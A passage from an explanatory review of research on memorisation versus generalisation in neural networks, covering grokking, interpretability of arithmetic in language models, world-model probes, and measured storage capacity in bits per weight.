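The limit isn't sharp, however. At 173, 181 and 191, five networks still grokked in all ten runs. At one additional size for 197, eight of ten runs had a short delay, and at one size for 199, seven did. Song and Ye also measured both times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, and the curves crossed at all six, although according to the formulas, they shouldn't have. Requiring a delay in every run is also a harder standard to meet when typical delays are only an epoch or two.

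Reducing the data brought grokking back. With p = 197 and five runs per size, networks trained on 40% of the pairs instead of half grokked consistently from about 760,000 weights upwards. With 25% of the pairs, grokking began at about 107,000 weights. This agrees with Varma and colleagues' finding that more data favours the rule, although their theory concerns which solution lasts rather than how fast each one forms.

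Weight decay doesn't seem to be necessary for delayed generalisation. For two primes, Song and Ye found sizes at which every run generalised late without weight decay. They still used dropout, though, which is another regularisation technique and may have had a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they trained without any regularisation.

### How much of the network the rule takes up

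In modular arithmetic, these experiments strongly support premise 3, because researchers have identified an algorithm and shown that the network's answers depend on it. But the task is unusually favourable, since it has an exact rule and no exceptions. The learned rule also works only for a fixed set of numbers. A network trained on numbers from 0 to 112 cannot take 200 as an input.

According to the first half of premise 4, the algorithm needs fewer weights than storing the cases it replaces. For p = 113 and p = 139, the smallest networks that solved nearly all the divisions were only slightly smaller than the size at which a network should be able to store the training answers. The difference in size should increase with p, because the number of pairs grows roughly as p².

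The results at 197 support this. The training answers amount to about 147,000 bits, while the smallest network tested had an estimated capacity of about 85,000 bits. At least one run at this size still got 98% of the unseen divisions right. Unless the capacity estimate is much too low, this network didn't have room to store all its training answers one by one.

No one appears to have measured what share of a network's weights the finished rule occupies. The closest measurements are of the output layer. In ten networks of about 550,000 weights, each trained with the prime 97 or 113, Song and Ye found four to nine dominant frequencies out of a possible 48 or 56. Keeping only these left a median accuracy of 94%, and removing them lowered it from 99.5% to 53%. Removing the same number of other frequencies made almost no difference. However, the output layer holds less than 3% of the weights,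 so these tests left most of the network unchanged. The 53% may also include stored answers, because half of the pairs tested came from the training set.

In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, the rule needs only ten patterns in the output weights, but most of the 512 hidden units help compute them. One version of network A similarly spreads the computation across ten units.

In the experiments on division modulo 197, a network with about 107,000 weights learned such a rule. Networks with 10 million weights learned the same divisions, so they had nearly a hundred times as many weights as the task required. Division modulo 197 has no further regularity to learn, so the second half of premise 4, that training puts the freed weights to use, could not have been true of these networks.

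## Whether large language models learn general algorithms

Language models are a harder test of premise 3 than modular addition, because they learn from a mixture of facts, quotations, stories, sums and code, and a single set of weights has to handle all of it. Researchers have looked for general algorithms in these models by tracing the computation behind particular answers and by testing how the models extrapolate when they learn a new task.

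Language models learn at least one general procedure, which is carried out by attention heads called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If a story has an invented character called Zorba Quill, an induction head can supply "Quill" after the next "Zorba", even though the name never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads are the main mechanism by which language models pick up patterns from the text in front of them. But copying is one of the simplest algorithms, and arithmetic is a harder test.

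### Addition by a collection of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts that produce the answer. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 6 to 70 billion weights. To test a part, the researchers replaced its output with its output on a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the end of the problem, and hidden units in the second half of the network then build up the answer. When the researchers kept only the important parts and replaced the outputs of the others with averages, the right answer kept 96% of its score.

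Within each of those later layers, about 200 hidden units, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. Most respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain interval. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorised table.

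An invented example shows how such a bag can get a sum right. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38, and four of its rules apply. Each rule gives one point to every answer it favours:

| Answer | 40s plus 30s: favour 70 to 88 | Sum is roughly 80 to 95: favour that range | Last digits 7 and 8: favour numbers ending in 5 | Odd plus even: favour odd numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
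| 83 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 84 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 85 gets four points, although no rule carries a digit or computes the exact sum. It would still win by a point without the rule about odd numbers, but it would tie with 81, 83 and 87 without the rule about last digits.

Removing a rule has a similar effect on the real models. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units that matched one heuristic, accuracy on problems to which that heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. In Pythia, disabling 25 units per layer, chosen from the heuristics that fit a particular problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

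The heuristics formed gradually. The earliest published Pythia checkpoint that was good at arithmetic already relied on them. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, such as a memorised table, whereas networks that grok memorise first.

The classification depends on human judgement, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the categories after looking at what the units respond to, and a unit that fits the category "first number is even" may be part of something more systematic. The models they studied also process a number such as 226 as a single token, the unit of text a model processes in one step. People add long numbers digit by digit, so a model that processes single digits might add differently.

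### The same sums as rotations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it studied represent a number both as a point on a line and as positions on several dials, which make one full turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The combined shape is a kind of helix. The models add two numbers by adding their positions on each dial, as the small networks that learned modular addition do. For 47 + 38, the dial with period 10 has 47 at 0.7 of a turn and 38 at 0.8. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at half a turn, the position of 5. On the dial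 with period 100, 0.47 and 0.38 make 0.85 of a turn, the position of 85.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum but replaced its internal representation of the first number with the one from another sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix worked less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5. There, the full representation raised the score by 7.86 and the helix by 5.16, less than a generic summary of the representation did.

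Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together. Hidden units in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the computation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods a model combines.

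The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A hidden unit that reads the dial with period 2 responds to even numbers, and one that reads the dial with period 10 responds to a particular last digit, so either could look like a heuristic. The accounts differ on whether one mechanism adds the dials for all pairs of numbers or separate units handle separate groups of sums. Nobody has isolated that step in these models. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of the sums wrong, which is some evidence against a single clean procedure. But a general procedure with noisy parts could also make errors, and all three models did worse on larger numbers.

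*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. It found parallel paths, one that estimates the answer and one that computes its last digit exactly. For example, if the first path estimates 47 + 38 as 83 and the second computes a last digit of 5, combining them gives 85, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 83. This works for any pair of numbers as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

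Two rules of thumb can therefore combine into an exact procedure. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, which have 100 combinations, so a hundred stored cases and a decent estimate are enough for all 10,000 sums. Adding on paper also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and it is still an algorithm. Premise 3 depends on how many new cases each stored piece covers.

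The tracing method adds some uncertainty. Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes applying it to a "replacement model", which swaps some of the original model's components for more interpretable ones trained to imitate them. A path through the replacement may not exist in the original, so the researchers need to check it by intervening on the original model. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised the two papers, notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. A model that stored its cases separately would be unlikely to share circuits in this way.

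### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Interpreting hidden units is difficult, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested models without examining their internals in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They wanted to know whether a model that predicts sequences well has learned the world model behind them, meaning the hidden state that determines what can happen next. In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces. For a planet, it is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

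Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, measures how a model generalises from a few examples. The researchers make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state. For Othello, they give each board a random label of 0 or 1. They train the model briefly on 100 examples, record its predictions for other sequences of moves, and repeat this with 100 such datasets. If the model generalises according to the board, it should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards.

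In the planetary test, a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), even in solar systems it had not seen. But the probe showed little bias towards the Newtonian state. After the brief extra training, the model's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

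The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions at the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. One was a cosine of a cosine of one mass and did not include distance. When the researchers gave a simple learner the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

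Some of these failures, though not all, may be because the training task didn't require the model to learn what was tested. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a heavy sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other. To predict positions, the model needed only the shape and timing of each ellipse, which the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described before Newton explained them. But in the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also got nearly the same results in another experiment, which used pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

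The Othello results are more mixed. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training did not help on this measure. Training on games did teach the model something useful about the board, since it raised accuracy at identifying which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

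Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the legal moves right. One would expect this if a network learns only as much about the state as its training rewards. Premise 3 refers to "the simplest adequate function", and a function can be adequate for predicting legal moves without representing the whole board.

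A smaller experiment tested three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, with no label identifying the numbers as forces, and had to predict the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor across five solar systems. Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data, so the test shows only that they did not apply it to unlabelled numbers.

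### The same picture from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's complete output. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked best, while a program altered and enlarged the networks that drew them. The researchers trained the other, which has the same design, with SGD to reproduce the skull.

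The skull is nearly symmetrical, and in the evolved network this symmetry appears in the early layers, with both halves of the picture depending on the same weights. Changing a single weight can make the mouth taller or close one eye, and the result still looks like a skull. The SGD network shows no symmetry until its final layer, and changing one of its weights usually distorts the picture in a disorderly way.

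Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because several mechanisms do the work of one, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. A fractured network also wastes capacity in a way that deletion tests would miss. If one set of weights draws the left half of the skull and another draws the right, deleting either would damage the image, even though one set could have drawn both halves.

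The comparison is evidence against the idea that SGD reliably finds the most compact algorithm, because a network of the same design could have implemented a more compact one. But the training data covered every pixel, so there were no unseen cases on which symmetry could have helped. A language model constantly has to process new text, so shared mechanisms should help it much more.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3. Asked how many things a person with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers has, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. If one mechanism did all the counting, the objects shouldn't matter. They admit that such failures are harder to find in newer models, but argue that a network can be fractured inside and still produce the right output every time, as in the skull example. Correct answers alone therefore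 can't confirm or refute the hypothesis for a large model, and testing it requires examining the model's internals.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the weights used to recite training text from those that many tasks share. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so its own loss rises steeply in a few directions. Because these directions differ from passage to passage, the loss averaged over many examples is nearly flat along them and curved mainly along directions that many examples share. For example, a change that raises the loss by 1,000 on one example in a million raises the average by only 0.001, whereas a change that raises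 it by 1 on every example raises the average by 1.

The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with published training data. They estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text and then removed the flattest components from some weight matrices in three layers. The share of memorised passages the model could recite word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

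Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual questions fell by up to 78% of its original value for the rarest kinds of relation, such as who runs a company, but hardly changed for common ones.

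The top of the table supports premise 3. Models can still do logical reasoning and reading comprehension without narrowly used components, so these abilities seem to depend on mechanisms that many inputs share. The drop in arithmetic fits Nikankin and colleagues' account, since a unit that is useful only for results between 150 and 180 would look flat on average. But a sum has to be exactly right, so slight damage to a general but delicate circuit could have the same effect. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

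They also tested the method on an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, so they knew what it had memorised. The edit reduced the share of random labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited classifier gave most of the mislabelled images their true label. It had therefore learned a general way to recognise those images and stored the random labels as exceptions.

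A simpler method that ignores curvature and removes the weakest patterns in a weight matrix did about as well as the curvature method on the 7-billion-weight model, though less well on a smaller one. The flat and curved components overlap in what they do. In one layer, the flattest half responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related result for image generators, using the curvature of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. As a model began to memorise, the curvature for training images separated from that for other images. But the curvature did not show how many copies of an image the training set contained, so it is more useful for tracking overall memorisation than for finding individual memorised images.

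### Whether the tools are to blame

People who think that networks learn programs argue that the messier findings may reflect the methods used to study the networks. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor that runs Atari games. They recorded the activity of individual transistors and disabled them to see which games stopped working, but this did not reveal how the chip processes information. The chip runs programs, but a single transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. A language model might likewise run a clean program that looks like a jumble of heuristics when examined unit by unit. On this view, researchers found a clear algorithm for modular addition because the network was small and strong regularisation made the algorithm easy to read.

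The analogy is a good reason not to conclude that a model has no algorithm just because nobody has found one. Anthropic's researchers say in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that they don't understand how models do most of what they do. But the analogy could also excuse any messy finding, so its defenders should say what would count against it.

One such observation would come from testing the tools on a network that engineers have built to carry out a chosen algorithm, with its hidden units mixed so that no single unit is readable. If a method recovers that algorithm but finds only heuristics in a trained network of similar size, poor tools are no longer a good explanation. Another observation would come from disrupting parts of a model. If it has one mechanism for addition, disrupting that mechanism should affect sums about pencils and sums about chickens equally. If researchers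 could repeatedly break one kind of sum and leave the other intact, the model would have at least two mechanisms. Researchers have already found that disabling a heuristic mainly harms the problems it applies to, which suggests separate mechanisms, although with a lot of overlap.

The reply also doesn't help with the planetary results, because Vafa and colleagues didn't examine the model's internals. A defender could still say that the model represents the Newtonian state but doesn't use it after brief training on a new task. In that case the algorithm is of little use for new cases, and general algorithms were interesting because they would handle new cases.

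### How much capacity goes on cases

None of these studies measured what share of a language model's capacity stores individual cases. Merullo and colleagues kept the components that accounted for 60% of the estimated curvature in the matrices they edited, which is not the same as keeping 60% of the weights. The removed components were in use, because removing them raised the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8 on a general collection of text. This increase equals about a quarter of a bit of extra loss per token. Some of the lost capacity had stored facts that could not be derived from a rule, so it was not wasted.

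Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the hidden units in each of 16 layers for each arithmetic operation. The four operations therefore use at most roughly 6% of the units in those layers, even if they share none, and many of these units probably have other uses. Replacing the heuristics with a perfect calculator would free only a small part of the model. If handling individual cases takes up a large share of the model's capacity, most of that share must be used for things other than arithmetic, perhaps rare facts and memorised passages.

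Under singular learning theory, exact addition is probably a better use of capacity than a collection of heuristics, even when the training text seldom contains sums. Suppose sums make up one token in 100,000 and exact addition would lower the loss on each by 1. Over a trillion tokens, the total loss would fall by 10 million. The penalty for complexity is λ log n, and the logarithm of a trillion is about 27.6, so this reduction would justify raising λ by about 360,000. A Bayesian learner would therefore adopt even a very elaborate adding circuit. If a trained model keeps its heuristics instead, a more likely reason is that gradient descent tends to find solutions that can be learned in parts, in which case the remaining errors would be avoidable.

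The planetary model is different because its heuristics already predict positions almost perfectly. Learning a law of gravity could hardly lower its training loss, although a short program could do the same task with far fewer than 109 million weights. The heuristics become a disadvantage when the model is used to predict forces. How wasteful a collection of heuristics is therefore depends on the tasks considered, and the training data may not include the ones that matter later.

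These results come from models released by mid-2025, and most of the detailed tracing used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms for the same sum, so larger or newer models could rely less on heuristics, or have more of them.

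## How much a network can store and how it packs it

To judge what share of a network's capacity is used for individual cases, we need to know how large that capacity is. Capacity is the most information that training can make a network store about random data. It is easily confused with the size of the file that holds the weights and with the number of different functions the weights can express, both of which are larger.

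*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) estimates the bits needed to write down a whole model by multiplying the number of weights by the number of bits per weight. This file size sets an upper limit on capacity. With W weights of c bits each, there are 2^(cW) possible files, so the network can compute at most 2^(cW) functions. To store any list of N yes-or-no labels, it needs a different function for each of the 2^N lists, so W must be at least N/c, as *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concludes.

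The number of functions gives a tighter limit, because different files can hold the same function. For example, the ten hidden units of toy network B can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, so about 22 bits of its file encode only their order, which doesn't affect the output. Training may also never find many of the functions that the weights could express. Capacity is what remains after both losses, and so far only experiments can show how much that is.

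### Storing random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity through compression. A language model gives a probability to each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability p of a whole string. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use these probabilities to write the string in about −log2 p bits. A string with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one with a probability of one in a million takes about 20. If training shortens a string's code, the weights must contain information that helps predict the string.

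A model can give a string a short code without having memorised it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic will give a short code to the 31 digits of 2^100 even if they were not in its training data. Morris and colleagues therefore divide the information in a model into *unintended memorisation*, which is information about the particular training set, and generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. They separate the two by using a reference model to represent that process. For ordinary text, the reference is a model trained on far more text than the one under study. If the reference model encodes a sentence in 200 bits and the trained model encodes it in 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits, whereas if the trained model uses 220, it has memorised none.

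The main experiment used random strings, which give a model nothing to generalise because knowing one string doesn't help predict another. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. If a trained model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference.

The experimenters trained transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights on increasingly large sets of such strings, using a million weight updates with 2,048 strings per update. The models stored small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, adding strings did not increase the total number of bits stored. A model with 6.86 million weights reached 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings, or 3.65 bits per weight. Models of other shapes stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per weight, and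 the overall fit was about 3.6. The same constant predicted the total to within 2% on average when the string length or vocabulary size changed.

These models kept 16 bits for each weight. Using 32 bits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, an increase of 9%. About three quarters of the 16-bit file and seven eighths of the 32-bit file held nothing that this test could recover. Some of this apparently unused capacity may have been necessary during training, when gradient descent has to add up many tiny changes. Morris and colleagues also point out that the figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weights that would store more.

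### Why the measurements disagree

Other researchers have stored other kinds of random data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A computer picked each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random, for a total of 47.6 bits per person. The measurement covers these facts and the names, but not the wording of the sentences. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), and the model had to supply the third item. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports a similar test with a random number assigned to each pair of numbers.

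*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-string method to adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train on top of a large model while the model's weights stay frozen. People often share adapters without the model, so an adapter's capacity limits how much private training data it could reveal.

| Measurement | Data stored | Bits per trained weight |
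|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights of a small model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on the same model | Random strings | 2.0–3.4 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | Random answers | 2.9 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | Biographical facts | 2.0–2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | Biographical facts | about 1 |
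| Basareh and colleagues, 1,560 facts or more | Random facts | 2.0–2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |

Much of the spread comes from the amount of training. For biographies, training with a tenth as many repetitions halved the figure. In the random-string experiment, each of the 35,700 strings that filled the 6.86-million-weight model would have come up about 57,000 times. Tan and colleagues measured 3.04 bits per weight in a single small model after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Each doubling of the training added less than the one before.

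The wording of the biographies may account for some of the rest. A model trained on them has to learn English sentences as well as facts, but the capacity measurement counts only the facts. Measured capacity was slightly lower when each person's biography always had the same wording than when the wording varied. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this difference to the model using some of its capacity to memorise sentences.

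Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 bits per weight is harder to explain. They count only the answer to each question, but *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* counts the same way, and its two-layer transformer stored 2.9 bits per weight. A difference in training is therefore a more likely cause. Song and Ye used dropout in their arithmetic runs, which makes exact storage harder, and it would have lowered the measured capacity if they also used it in those runs.

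Capacity estimates also differ because papers count different weights. Basareh and colleagues report that capacity grows exponentially with a transformer's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A one-layer transformer about 19 wide memorised all 49,920 facts in their largest set, which contain 700,000 bits. That is 2.2 bits for each weight in the model, much like the other estimates. But 99% of those weights are in the vocabulary table, which has a trained row of 19 numbers for each of 16,640 names. Counting only the other 4,600 or so weights would give about 150 bits each, far more than a weight can hold.

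The adapter experiments show that adapters with about the same number of weights can store different amounts of information. Three adapters of about 37,000 weights each stored between 2.03 and 3.06 bits per weight, depending on where in the network they sat. Those attached to attention layers stored the least. The frozen model underneath made an even larger difference. An adapter stored 0.71 bits per weight on a frozen model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on one trained on text.

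One might take this to mean that storage needs learned features, but Tan and colleagues found a simpler cause. In the random model, a token's score could hardly exceed 3.8 while the other 2,047 scores stayed near zero. Scores turn into probabilities by way of the exponential function, so the highest possible probability was

e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2%

A token at that probability still takes about 5.5 bits to encode, so the adapter could save at most half of the 11 bits, however well its weights encoded the string. When the experimenters added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter on the random model stored 3.23 bits per weight, more than on either trained model. One badly set number can therefore make a large part of a network's capacity unusable, and inspecting the adapter's own weights would not reveal the problem.

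### Eight billion weights and fifteen trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues say that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of data. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 1/1,900 of the size of its training data.

The 7 TB figure comes to less than half a byte per token. An English token is typically about four characters long, so the raw text probably took up nearer 60 TB, which would make the ratio one in 17,000. Both ratios understate capacity relative to what there is to learn, because the raw size of a text greatly overstates its information. Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography has about 330 characters and takes more than 2,600 bits as a plain file, but its facts amount to 47.6 bits. Most of the letters are predictable from the spelling of words, and many of the words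 are predictable from grammar and habit.

A language model's perplexity measures how much information in a text the model fails to predict, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. Merullo and colleagues found a perplexity of 19.0 for OLMo-2 7B on general text, which is about 4.2 bits per token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would contain roughly 8 TB of unpredicted information, close to the figure that Morris and colleagues give. Training can reduce this amount only if the model learns further regularities or memorises the text, and the model has room to memorise only about one part in 2,000 of it.

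Large language models have little capacity relative to their training text, and storing a pattern that helps with millions of sentences is a far better use of that capacity than storing a single sentence. This is a reason to expect a good learner to store general patterns, but it isn't evidence of how well an actual model uses its 3.6 GB. The capacity is also not small compared with human knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits of facts, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

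### Does generalisation wait until the network is full?

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with short passages of web text, training models on sets of different sizes. Models memorised the small sets. Their predictions of new text got worse as the set grew towards the model's capacity, then quickly improved once the set exceeded it. The improvement began at around 100,000 passages, depending on the model's size.

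Researchers call this kind of curve *double descent*, because the test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model or the training set grows. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without enough room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads to generalisation. They describe the turning point as the start of grokking, although here the amount of data changes rather than the length of training.

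Networks can generalise while they still have unused capacity, so the claim that good networks waste little capacity does not follow simply from the fact that they generalise. Song and Ye's small transformers sometimes learned division without first memorising, even when they could have stored the training answers nearly three times over. The small Inception network also had room to memorise its true labels, yet it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly.

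The type of data probably affects how much a network memorises. Learning a rule for recognising frogs can replace memorising thousands of labels, but grammar leaves most of a passage's content unexplained. A model that sees the same few passages thousands of times can therefore keep lowering its training loss by storing them, and become overconfident about new text. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) attributes such effects to competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. In its tests, larger models memorised more random answers to sums on a 113-hour clock, which would favour the memorising circuits in larger networks.

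Lack of room does not reliably lead to sharing either. Basareh and colleagues also built sets of facts with regularities. In one, every relation was symmetric, as "sibling of" is, so half of the facts followed from the other half. They then looked for the narrowest network that could learn each set, so the networks they compared had no room to spare. For sets of 360 facts or more, the symmetric facts needed narrower networks than random ones, but only after a thorough search for good training settings, including the strength of weight decay and the learning rate schedule. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, training failed to make use of the symmetry, and the networks needed the same width for symmetric facts as for random ones.

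Even models past their capacity memorise some individual passages. Morris and colleagues examined one such model, which had 20 million weights and was trained on English web text. Seventeen of its twenty most memorised passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. Patterns learned from English don't help predict such a passage, so memorising it lowers the loss by a lot. This uses capacity on a single case, but the model had hardly any other Japanese text from which to learn a general rule instead.

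### Room that training leaves empty

A trained network may not reach its storage limit. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on facts from a medical database. Given 100,000 facts, it learned 86,776. Given 50,000, it learned 46,811 and missed the other 6%, although the same design evidently had room for nearly twice as many. They could not explain why. Basareh and colleagues found that random batches sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss, which took many steps to recover, and that using every fact in every step prevented these jumps. The medical study used small batches, so the same problem may have affected it.

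Ordinary tasks can leave far more capacity unused. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per weight, it could have held more than 4 million bits. To estimate how much it stored about those particular sums, they compared how much it shortened the code for the training answers and for similar answers it had not seen, correcting for a chance difference in difficulty between the two sets. With supervised training, the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to the training sums. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, it stored about 57 bits and reached the same accuracy.

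The base model could already do most of these sums, so the adapter had little to learn beyond the format and a few corrections. This measurement leaves out general skills, which also take up room in the weights, but nothing else in the task seems likely to have filled 4 million bits. Such an adapter is a good example of a network that performs well, memorises almost nothing and leaves nearly all of its capacity unused.

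Pretraining on a large mixture of text is different, but a model may still fail to store what matters. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 repetitions of each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as many useful bits as it did without the junk. Putting a fixed marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. More repetition also helped. With 1,000 repetitions, the model stored about three quarters as many useful bits as it did with 100 repetitions and no junk. The junk therefore seems to have interfered more by slowing the learning of useful facts than by permanently taking up their space.

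Outsiders usually can't measure a commercial model's capacity directly, and often even its number of weights is secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer the number of weights from what a model knows. The test has 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The most obscure cover facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. A model can't work out such answers, so it must have stored them. Li calibrated the test on 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights (R² of 0.91), so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of points.

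Li's estimates are rough, with a 90% prediction interval from about a third to three times the estimated size. A model that refuses to answer will also look smaller than it is. The selection of questions somewhat favours the result, because Li dropped any question that a stronger model in a reference group got wrong and a weaker one got right. If the stronger models were usually larger, this removed some of the evidence that size might not matter.

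Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models knew hardly any more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, while on reasoning tests small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones. If poor training had left much of the early models' factual storage empty, later models of the same size should know more, so all of them may have been close to a limit. But the limit could also lie in the data, because a fact that appears only a few times on the web gets far fewer than the 1,000 repetitions that storage at 2 bits per weight seems to require. The trend in reasoning also suggests that older models used the weights they devoted to reasoning less well than they could have.

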